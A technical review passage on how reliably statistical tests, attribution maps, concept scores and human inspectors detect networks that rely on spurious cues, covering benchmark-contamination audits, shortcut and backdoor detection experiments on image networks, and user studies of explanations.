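The smallest reliance an inspection can detect also depends on how it combines the readings. Suppose normal networks are all alike, and the cue raises the reading by five standard deviations on 1% of scans and does nothing on the rest. Over 299 scans, the average rises by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and a test of the average detects the cue about 24% of the time. On the same readings, a test that uses only the highest one detects it about 94% of the time, with the threshold set so that the whole batch still has a 5% false-alarm rate. When reliance is weak, the average works better, because no single reading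 stands out and only the average can combine the weak evidence across scans.

### A precedent from benchmark contamination

Researchers who look for benchmark contamination, the leak of test questions into a model's training data, have studied a similar problem in more detail. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three detection methods on 25 language models and got the right outcome in only 201 of 335 cases. One method flagged ordinary differences between two sets of questions as signs of training. Another usually found nothing because the benchmarks had too little text to build the comparison it needed.

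In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) distinguish invalid comparisons from underpowered ones. A comparison is invalid if the suspect questions and the unseen control questions differ in anything besides exposure. It is underpowered if the two sets are properly matched but have too few questions to show the difference. Adding questions fixes the second problem but can worsen the first by making a spurious difference look more certain.

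To check validity, Shihab and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from the text alone, which it should fail to do if the comparison is valid. In their first six comparisons, the classifier had an AUROC of about 0.95 because the two sets came from different collections. They declared all six invalid as evidence of memorisation. They then split single collections at random and trained models on one half, which brought the AUROC close to 0.5. The equivalent mistake for hidden cues is to compare a suspect network with reference networks trained with a different recipe.

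#### The information limit

Let α be the fraction of a benchmark that the model saw in training, and m the number of questions in the audit. Each reading comes from one distribution if the question is unseen and from another if it is seen. For any reading y, let r(y) be its probability for a seen question divided by its probability for an unseen one. Shihab and colleagues define ρ² as the average of (r(y) − 1)² over unseen questions. If the two distributions are identical, ρ is zero. They prove that for every possible test

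false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ½ √[(1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1]

A yes-or-no reading that comes out "yes" for 5% of unseen questions and 20% of seen ones has a ρ of about 0.69. If the model saw 10% of the benchmark and the auditor uses it to check 100 questions at a 5% false-alarm rate, the hit rate cannot exceed 44%, however she combines the readings.

A practical audit usually averages some score. Shihab and colleagues call the gap between the score's averages for seen and unseen questions, divided by its standard deviation for unseen questions, its efficacy e, and show that e is never larger than ρ. For 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, the approximate number of questions is

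m = 6.18/(αe)²

This is the formula for weak reliance again, with a standard deviation of 1 and an effect of αe, which also accounts for rarity. For a test that averages, a cue with an efficacy of 0.5 on 40% of inputs is as hard to detect as one with an efficacy of 2 on 10%. The limit itself depends on ρ, which can be far larger than e when the affected readings would almost never occur normally. That is why testing the highest reading could work so much better than testing the average in the example above.

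The formula can also be solved for the smallest fraction of the benchmark that a model must have seen for an audit to detect it with 80% power. With 1,000 questions and an efficacy of 0.5, that fraction is about 16%. With 500 questions and an efficacy of 0.1, the audit would have only about 72% power even if the model had seen the entire benchmark.

#### The planner

The formula overstated power when Shihab and colleagues tested it. In nine comparisons that passed their validity checks, with a true fraction of 20%, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 questions, which should have produced 80% power. Actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. They suspect that the bell-curve approximation breaks down at such small numbers and that their test was cautious, but they did not isolate the cause.

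Their planner replaces the formula with simulation. It takes scores from questions whose status is known, mixes them in the chosen proportion, and runs the real test many times at each candidate audit size. It picks the smallest size that reaches 80% power in at least nine out of ten resamplings of the data, then checks that size on unused data. If the size falls short, the planner tries 1.5 times and twice as many questions, and it returns no size if those fall short too. It returned an audit size in eight of the nine comparisons, with actual power between 78.5% and 92%. In the ninth it returned none, while the formula had given a size of 22 questions, which yielded 1% power. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can also fall back on simulation when its sample-size formula doesn't fit.

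The tests used small models, the largest with about 410 million weights. Shihab and colleagues had not yet tried to predict the failures that Zarzecki and colleagues recorded. The planner also needs examples known to be seen and unseen, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. Someone looking for an unknown cue also lacks inputs that she knows are affected. She could calibrate on cues of known strength planted in her own networks, provided that the cue in the suspect model would leave a similar trace.

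### What to report when an inspection finds nothing

An inspector who finds nothing should state the smallest effect she had a good chance of finding, along with the hit and false-alarm rates. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether software agents leak private information, does this for each part of the experiment. At 80% power, it could detect a difference as small as 11.7 percentage points with 117 cases and 17.2 points with 50. It treats comparisons between smaller subgroups as descriptive only.

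The smallest effect a test can detect changes how a null result should be read. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for recognising the intent of drones, found one correlation of only 0.080, but its test could not reliably detect correlations below 0.599. The result is therefore weak evidence that no relationship exists. The same audit planted artificial signals in its data and failed to detect even a correlation of 0.80 when the signal lay in a direction that its readings did not cover. Planted signals therefore need to resemble the cue in kind as well as in size. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) adds that finding a large planted pattern does not prove that an audit can find a moderate one.

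Suppose the inspector of the pneumonia network used 619 independent scans with tokens and 12 reference networks, with τ = 0.1 and σ = 1 as in the table. She could report that her test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 on the reading, and that smaller effects remain possible. If her method reliably recognises strongly affected scans, she could add that, with 95% confidence, they make up less than about 0.5% of scans like those she sampled. She should also say how she checked that the reference networks had the same training recipe, and how much reliance an effect of 0.28 corresponds to. She can learn the latter only from networks whose reliance someone has measured.

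## How much reliance does it take before attribution maps show the cue?

Several groups have trained image networks with different levels of a cue and made attribution maps for each network. Their results don't yet establish a detection limit. In a 2022 experiment, one method identified a network that had seen the cue on only 10% of its training images, but four other methods missed at least half of the networks in the same series. Later experiments use more levels and report readings that change with the level of the cue, but they don't show the level at which the readings can be distinguished from those of normal networks.

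### A number printed in the corner

Denain and Steinhardt trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 numbered classes. As the cue, they printed the number of the correct class at the bottom right of training images. They trained four networks, with the cue on 100%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the images respectively. The printed number was always correct, so precision stayed at 100% and only coverage varied. Their 12 reference networks were trained without the numbers and differed from one another only in random seed.

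They tried five ways of picturing what a network does with an image. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x₀, moves in a straight line to the real image x, and adds up the gradient of the class score f along the way:

(x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∇f( x₀ + α(x − x₀) ) dα

Guided Backpropagation takes the gradient at the real image only, and discards negative signals as it works back through the layers. Grad-CAM combines the activations of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backpropagation. The fifth method, Caricatures, constructs a new image that exaggerates whatever a chosen layer responds to in the original, so it is not an attribution method.

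To decide whether a network was abnormal, they compared its pictures with those of the reference networks. Let z be the suspect's map of an image, zᵢ the map from reference network i, and d a measure of how different two pictures look to people. The anomaly score is

A = [ (1/n) Σᵢ d(z, zᵢ) ] / [ (2/(n(n − 1))) Σ d(zᵢ, zⱼ) ]

where n is 12 and the lower sum runs over all pairs of reference networks. The top is the suspect's average distance from the references, and the bottom is the average distance between two references. A score of 1.5 means that the suspect's map is half as far again from a normal map as normal maps are from each other. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 random test images, and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every reference network.

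Integrated Gradients detected all four networks. Guided Backpropagation detected two, and Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and Caricatures detected one each. Guided Backpropagation missed the network with numbers on 30% of its images. Its total rose to three under one of the three distance measures (d), while Integrated Gradients detected all four networks under every measure.

With 12 references, this rule has a nominal false-alarm rate of 7.7%, but the true rate could be higher. The paper doesn't specify whether the calculation includes each reference network's distance from its own map, which is zero. If it does, the references average 11/12, or 0.92, while a new normal network would average 1. The paper also includes no test on a new normal network. The closest substitutes are three networks trained without one class of images and one trained on pictures with blurred faces, all of which behave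 normally on most photographs. None of the five methods flagged any of these networks in the main analysis, so false alarms were probably not common.

The 50 test images had no numbers on them, so Integrated Gradients showed only that the networks handled ordinary photographs unusually. An inspector could learn from this that something was wrong, but not that a number in the corner was the cause. Denain and Steinhardt also did not report how often adding the number changed a network's answer. The result at 10% therefore concerns the networks' exposure to the cue in training, where it never pointed to a wrong answer, rather than how strongly they relied on it.

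To test whether the maps point to the cue, they made another 80 maps for each network, 40 of images with the number and 40 of images without it. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the anomaly score separated the two groups. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 are compatible with guessing.

| Method | 10% of images | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
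| Guided Backpropagation | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Caricatures performed close to chance at almost every layer and dose. No method improved steadily as the dose rose, and Integrated Gradients did worst at the highest dose. Denain and Steinhardt found this surprising. A likely reason is that a network trained only on photographs with numbers also treats plain photographs strangely, so both groups of maps look abnormal. Consistent with this, the network's accuracy on plain photographs fell sharply, while networks trained at lower doses lost very little. If so, the detection score fell because plain photographs were no longer normal for the network, not because the network relied less on the number.

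### Backdoors, and the choice of test images

The same study included six backdoored networks. Some of their training images had a trigger and a false label, and in three of the networks these made up 30% to 50% of all training images. These networks lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs, but were almost always wrong on images with the trigger.

On 50 random images without triggers, Caricatures detected all six networks, Guided Backpropagation four, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM three each, and Integrated Gradients one. When Denain and Steinhardt compared images with and without the trigger, all four attribution methods separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in every network, while most Caricature layers did much worse. So Integrated Gradients missed five networks in the first test because those images didn't contain the trigger.

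Caricatures did well in the detection test partly because Denain and Steinhardt averaged over seven layers. No single layer detected more than five of the six backdoors, and two layers detected none.

A method can miss a problem because the images were an unlucky choice or because it can't detect the problem even on relevant images. The networks that no method flagged include both cases. Only about one ImageNet photograph in 1,000 belongs to any given class, so a random set of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one from the class that a network never saw. But even when Denain and Steinhardt picked photographs from the missing class, most methods did little better than guessing. By contrast, the network trained on blurred faces had lost the most accuracy on harmonicas, and on harmonica pictures with faces, all four attribution methods had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.87, so the maps did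 contain evidence that the 50 random photographs hadn't revealed.

Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, using reference networks with exactly the same training recipe as most of the suspect networks. So they treat failures as strong evidence and successes as weak evidence.

### Networks that had to use the cue

A map that doesn't change at a low dose might be correct, because the network may have ignored the cue. Zhou and colleagues removed this doubt with label reassignment. They gave bird photographs random labels and altered only the images labelled positive, so a network could do better than chance only by using the alteration. The cue was a watermark, a blur, added noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy.

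For these 70, nearly all of a correct map should fall on the altered region. Zhou and colleagues measured the share that did:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the altered region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, and two methods that hide parts of the image and record the effect, LIME and SHAP. None came close to 100% consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image. Since a random map would score 40%, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it, although the network could gain nothing from the pixels outside.

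The maps tended to reveal reliance on a watermark's presence better than reliance on its absence. A network can learn to classify a photograph as negative because it has no watermark. The map should then highlight the patch of ordinary background where the watermark would have been. LIME and similar methods can hide an existing watermark, but they can't easily add one to a photograph that lacks it.

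Zhou and colleagues also made maps at intermediate stages of training. The labels were random, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from the cue, and the maps therefore show roughly how attribution changes as reliance grows. With SHAP and a watermark, the share of attribution on the cue rose steadily as accuracy improved. For the other methods and cues, it rose only slightly or moved erratically, even though the network went from not using the cue to using almost nothing else.

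A separate experiment covered the 120 networks in which r, the probability of keeping the original label, ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. In a near-perfect network, the cue's share of the credit under the Shapley value is at least 1.5 − r, which is all of it at r = 0.5, at least 70% at 0.8 and at least half at 1.0. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose. Plain gradients also followed the expected range for watermarks, but only on images that contained one. For the other cues, even SHAP showed no such trend.

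Making the cue easier to see didn't help most methods either. The share rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks, which were made more visible with a larger font. This exception is less useful in practice, because an inspector least needs a map when the watermark is large.

Results on text were similar. Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Its attention weights set how much each word contributed to its summary of the review, and researchers often treat such weights as attributions. Articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight and made up 7.9% of the words.

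In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of a review carried information, while those in the first half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received 12.0% of the attention on average and the uninformative ones 12.6%. An inspector who followed these weights would have flagged as many uninformative articles as informative ones. Networks that must first select a few words and answer from those alone did much better on the simple version, usually picking out the articles almost perfectly. On the harder version, some still selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones.

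Results on chest X-rays were more encouraging. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added three kinds of artificial cue to the images and tested five attribution methods, along with Attri-Net, a network designed to explain its own answers. SHAP and Attri-Net performed best, and the researchers concluded that both can reliably identify faulty behaviour. SHAP's lead is consistent with the bird experiments. However, the conclusion applies to cues the researchers had added themselves, so they knew where to look. Adebayo and colleagues were much more doubtful that such maps help a practitioner who doesn't know the cue.

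### Maps of the training images

These results are from 2023 or earlier, and more recent work confirms the problem with absent cues. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, using sheep pictures with a red square in the corner. The network then misclassified sheep without a square as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such error mainly highlights the sheep, because the error came from the missing square, which the map could not highlight.

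Their solution is to make the heatmap on a training image. They start with a score for how a training example z affects a test example z′:

S(z, z′) = cos( ∇L(z), ∇L(z′) )

Here L is the network's error on an example, and ∇L is the direction of weight change that increases that error fastest. If the directions for z and z′ agree, a training step on z also reduces the error on z′, and if they oppose each other, the step increases it. Bacha and George compute how S changes with each pixel of the training image. In the sheep example, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares.

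They checked whether such maps find pixels that matter, using 1,000 pairs of ordinary images. For each pair, they blanked out all but the map's top 20% of pixels in the training image, trained the network on it for one more step, and measured the error on the test image. On average the error fell by 0.078, whereas keeping a random 20% of pixels raised it by 0.083.

The graded experiment used small pictures of dogs, ships and cars. Bacha and George put a coloured square on a share of the dog pictures, at 17 levels from 0% to 100%, and trained a network from scratch at each level. To measure reliance, they added the square to ships in the test set. As the share rose, the networks soon began to classify these ships as dogs. They still recognised dogs without a square until almost every dog in training had one. Testing only dogs without a square would therefore have placed the start of reliance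 at far too high a share.

For the maps, they took five ships with squares at each level, found the ten training images that most opposed the correct answer for each, and recorded how many of the brightest 10% of pixels fell inside the square. This share rose with the dose, as did the misclassification of ships. Of these experiments, this one tests the most closely spaced doses, and it includes a network with no cue. But each level has only one network, and its 50 maps can't show how much the share would vary if the network were retrained. The procedure also starts from ships with squares on them, which an inspector would have only if she already suspected the square, although a mistake on an ordinary photograph could lead her to it, as it did with the sheep.

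### Comparing a network's maps with those of a cue predictor

Some cues can't be recognised on a map even if it highlights the right pixels. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, but doctors generally can't point to what gives it away. OSCAR, a method from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, deals with this by comparing the suspect with two other networks. A baseline network learns the same task from data in which the cue is balanced, and a cue predictor learns to identify the cue itself. The method has four steps:

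1. Divide each heatmap into regions and rank the regions by average brightness.
2. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, to give each network a single profile.
3. Use linear regression to predict the suspect's profile from the baseline's, and keep what is left over, e_S. Do the same for the cue predictor, to get e_C.
4. Calculate the partial correlation ρ = corr(e_S, e_C).

A high ρ means that the suspect model's attribution maps overlap with the cue predictor's more than the task alone explains.

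Achara and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue, and to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. Each training set had 10,000 images. In the most biased sets, only 50 images contradicted the link between cue and answer. Other sets had 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 of these counterexamples, where 5,000 would remove the link.

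With 50 counterexamples, ρ was 0.96 for faces and 0.91 for X-rays in one type of network, and 0.85 and 0.79 in another. As counterexamples were added, the networks did better on the groups they had handled worst, and ρ fell towards zero on X-rays and became negative on faces. Achara and colleagues interpret the negative values as the network using regions other than those that reveal gender.

The change of sign makes the low end hard to interpret, because ρ passes through zero while gender still predicts hair colour in the training data. A ρ of zero therefore doesn't show that the network ignores gender. The p-values come from shuffling the regions 10,000 times, so they test whether two profiles match better than random arrangements would. They don't measure how often a network trained on balanced data would give the same reading, which is what an inspector needs to know. They are probably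 also too small, because neighbouring regions of a coarse Grad-CAM map have similar values and aren't independent.

There is better evidence that the highlighted regions matter when reliance is heavy. Inside a trained network, Achara and colleagues used the maps to turn down the regions associated with gender and turn up those associated with the task. Accuracy on the worst group of faces rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they made the same adjustments in other places, it averaged 21.1%. On X-rays, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell slightly in the other. Achara and colleagues suggest that signs of a patient's sex are spread across the chest and that fluid doesn't always appear in the same place, which would leave no single region to adjust.

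OSCAR's median rank is poorly suited to detecting rare reliance, because a cue that matters on only a few images hardly changes the median. A follow-up paper, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), keeps a separate result for each image and groups images with similar maps. Across five datasets, including images of birds, skin lesions and tissue slides, it found several patterns within the same dataset, with different error rates. The inspector still has to name the cue in advance, because the method needs a network trained to predict it.

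### Genuine features that lose their influence

A network that relies more on a cue may rely less on everything else. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test methods that score concepts people can name, such as smiling or blond hair. The paper's own method is the removal test for reliance, with a second model choosing what to remove. It finds 50 images that show a concept, hides the part of each image where the concept appears, and measures how much the probability of the answer drops.

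In the graded experiment, the cue was a coloured block in a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. The share of training images with a block ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. (One sentence of the paper mentions four levels, but the set-up and the results have eleven.) At each level, the researchers averaged the size of the scores for the genuine concepts, of which there were 26 for faces and 103 for everyday scenes, and they then calculated how this average correlated with the network's accuracy on images without blocks. Both should fall as the network comes to depend on the block, so a good method should produce a high positive correlation.

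| Method | Faces | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

PCBM (post-hoc concept bottleneck model) trains a simple model to reproduce the network's answers from concept scores, then uses that model's weights to measure each concept's importance. The three versions get their concept scores from different models. The first has a strongly negative result on faces because its importance scores for faces rose sharply at a dose of 100%, the dose at which the network could no longer classify faces without a block. An inspector who trusted those scores would have concluded that the network was relying on faces more than ever.

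None of these scores measures the block itself. An inspector could use them to see that genuine features have lost influence, but she would need other evidence to find out why, and a badly trained network might produce similar scores.

The design follows a shortcut experiment in earlier work by some of the same researchers. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, studied how far models exaggerate biases in their training data. They also increased reliance by removing genuine evidence instead of adding a cue. Their networks had to identify a person's gender from photographs that also showed objects such as skateboards or teddy bears. In four versions of the data, the person was fully visible, partly hidden, hidden except for the outline, or hidden by a rectangle. As less of the person remained, the networks had to depend more on the objects. This setup would be a useful test of attribution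 methods, but Tokas and colleagues used attribution scores as the standard and judged measures of bias by whether they rose with those scores. They therefore assumed that attribution follows reliance, so their experiment can't show whether it does.

### Why a rising reading is not a detection limit

A correlation across all doses can be high even if a method detects nothing at low doses. For example, if a method reads zero at every dose from 0% to 60%, and then 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, its correlation with dose is 0.83. That is about the same as the best results in the table above, yet the method can't distinguish a dose of 60% from none. The methods tested in *Hide and Seek* may not have this problem, but the correlations can't rule it out.

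A reading that rises with the first increase in dose can also mislead. Suppose that in networks without a cue, between 2% and 8% of a map's brightest pixels fall in the corner where the square would be, with an average of 5%. If a small dose raises the average to 6%, an inspector examining a single network still can't tell whether it has learned the cue. She needs the spread of readings at zero dose to set a threshold, and several networks at each higher dose to count how many exceed it.

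The graded experiments supply only parts of this. Denain and Steinhardt set a threshold using normal networks, but they trained one network per dose and checked the false-alarm rate only indirectly. Bacha and George's experiment and the *Hide and Seek* experiment both include a dose of zero, which gives a starting point for the curve but not a false-alarm rate. Achara and colleagues found ρ stable across training runs but give no false-alarm rate for networks trained on balanced data. Zhou and colleagues' test with uninformative articles comes closest to counting false alarms directly, but it measures how often words are wrongly highlighted in a network that did rely on a cue, not how often clean networks are wrongly flagged.

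## Can inspectors find a cue they have not been told about?

In many experiments on attribution maps, researchers deliberately chose images that contained the cue. An inspector who doesn't know the cue can't choose images this way and may not recognise the cue when a map highlights it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how much this matters using networks that relied on a cue almost completely, so weak reliance couldn't explain why an inspection missed the cue.

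### Maps of images with and without the cue

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five growth stages, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying ten dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background, and it appeared only in training images of one class. The researchers trained five networks for each condition, including normal networks for comparison, and made maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backpropagation.

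They compared pairs of maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and normally close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as strong. They built three measures from this index.

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | A reliant network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | The map points to the cue |
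| Cause for concern | A reliant network's map and a normal network's map, both of an image without the cue | An inspector who has no images with the cue sees little difference |
| False alarm | A reliant network's map and a normal network's map, both of an image with the cue | The normal network looks as suspicious as the reliant one |

An inspector who knows about the tag and has tagged images can often find it. On the known-cue measure, Guided Backpropagation scored between 0.76 and 0.88 across the three tasks, and the other methods scored between 0.47 and 0.79. With the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35 on any task. The result for blur is less certain because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

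Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps don't reveal a cue to someone who has only images without it. The results for Guided Backpropagation support this. Its cause-for-concern scores for the tag were 0.64 to 0.75, meaning that networks that relied on the tag produced maps similar to those from normal networks. The other three methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42, which is a weak resemblance on the researchers' own scale, so their maps differed between the reliant and normal networks. Maps from two normal networks might differ just as much, but the tables don't include that comparison. Denain and Steinhardt included one in their experiment with printed numbers, and Integrated Gradients flagged all four affected networks from plain photographs.

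In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) calculated the known-cue score for heatmaps of random noise and got 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity below 0.001 between random images. The similarity index therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the maps, so a score means little without a baseline calculated in the same way.

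### Tags also stand out in networks that ignore them

Even when the map for a tagged image highlights the tag, the network may not be using it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal networks' maps with the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. In the table, the first number in each pair is the score for networks that relied on the tag, and the second is for normal networks.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
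|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On hand X-rays, the networks that relied on the tag scored clearly higher than the normal networks. On dogs, the gap almost disappeared, and with plain gradients the normal networks' maps matched the ideal slightly better.

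A newer experiment suggests why. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first, on half of each in the second, so that it carried no information, and on no images in the third. The networks trained with the uneven split used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer associated with dogs.

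Clark and colleagues then used five attribution methods to map the same test images with and without the watermark. With the watermark present, its area received about twice the average importance in all three kinds of network. Its presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. When they compared only the networks trained with the uneven and even splits, the difference in training explained 2% or 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, also picked out the watermark. Clark and colleagues concluded that the maps mostly respond to whatever is bright or sharp-edged in the image.

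The watermark's importance was highest in the networks trained without it. If an inspector used such networks as references, a network that relied on the watermark would look less suspicious than the references by this measure.

### Concept lists and training examples

Concept activation (TCAV) produced fewer false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but it requires the inspector to name the cue. When they included the tag or the stripes in the list of concepts, TCAV's scores separated the networks that relied on the cue from the normal ones. The scores did not separate them for the blurred background, even when they tested for blur explicitly. When the list contained only ordinary features of a hand, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of network for any cue. They report only the outcome of the significance test, so we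 can't tell how large a difference the test could have missed.

One way around this is to generate the list automatically. ACE cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts, so it could in principle propose the tag without any hint, but only if the tag becomes a separate segment. When Adebayo and colleagues ran the segmentation step on tagged images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

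Training-data attribution gives the inspector a lead only if she starts from a tagged X-ray. A common check on these rankings could also falsely reassure her. It measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. Adebayo and colleagues found that this share rose in the networks that relied on a cue, even though a high share normally suggests that a network has learned sensible similarities.

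### What people conclude from explanations

To test whether people could use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge models that identify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

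| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who weren't warned about the cue didn't conclusively reject the faulty model with any explanation method. Among those who were warned, only the ones who saw TCAV scores rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues took this as evidence that explanations are of little use for detecting an unknown cue, and often of little use for detecting a known one.

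The explanations may have raised some doubt about the faulty model even without a warning. Among participants who had no warning, those who saw any kind of explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it 4. With both SmoothGrad and TCAV, the gap between the normal and faulty models was one point whether or not participants had a warning. With TCAV, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, which took the faulty model below the middle of the scale. The warning may have made these participants more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the models apart, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

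A rating is also an indirect measure of whether someone noticed the cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest. Shown only the backgrounds, the network was right 97% of the time. Maps from 15 attribution methods had similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 with a reference map of the background.

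In the accompanying study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. With gradient maps and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on a spurious cue and 4 for a normal model. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said that the faulty model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. A model that uses a shortcut usually gives the right answer on familiar images, so its predictions on those images don't reveal the fault.

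*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports the same difficulty in pilot studies, where people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. So some of the participants who recommended the faulty models may have seen the cue and not minded it.

### Information that people can't see

If people can't find the cue in an explanation, either the information isn't there or they can't read it. Cardozo and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the human inspector with a classifier. Their cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on those from the remaining 30 of each kind.

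The Explainer Divergence Score is the share of explanations that the classifier assigns to the right kind of network, so 0.5 is guessing. The idea comes from information theory. For a good enough classifier, the average error in bits is

loss ≈ 1 − D

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues' classifiers were rarely good enough for this approximation, so they report accuracy instead. A score well above 0.5 shows that the explanations differ between the two kinds of network. A score of 0.5 is weaker evidence, since the classifier may simply have failed to find a difference.

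They used two collections of simple computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and the other of solid objects in a room. The table gives the range of scores across the three cues.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Solid objects |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients heatmaps | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

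Every score was above chance, from 0.569 for concepts when the cue was noise to 1.00 for heatmaps when it was the square. These scores are for single explanations, but an inspector could combine many from the same network. A majority vote over 101 independent explanations, each with an accuracy of 0.569, would be right about 92% of the time. Explanations from one network aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

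The most surprising scores came from images that had no cue and belonged to a class unconnected with it. At least 98% of the time, the classifier could still tell from heatmaps of such images of solid objects whether the network had learned the cue. Cardozo and colleagues judged, without a user study, that these heatmaps showed nothing a person might use. An ideal heatmap of these images would not reveal whether the network had learned the cue, because the network should rely on the object either way. When the researchers built artificial heatmaps on this principle, the classifier scored 0.49. The classifier must therefore have used some trace of the training in the real heatmaps other than attribution to the cue.

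The result has limited implications for a real inspector because the classifier learned from 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on the cue. An inspector who could train 70 networks with the same cue and recipe as her suspect would already know what to look for. A classifier trained on networks with a square might also recognise networks with an unfamiliar cue, but in the main experiments Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same cue. Even so, given their results, the explanations probably contain some information. Clark and colleagues' experiment supports this. All five methods gave the watermark slightly but significantly more importance when it had been informative in training than when it had appeared on half of each class, though the difference was far too small to see in a single map.

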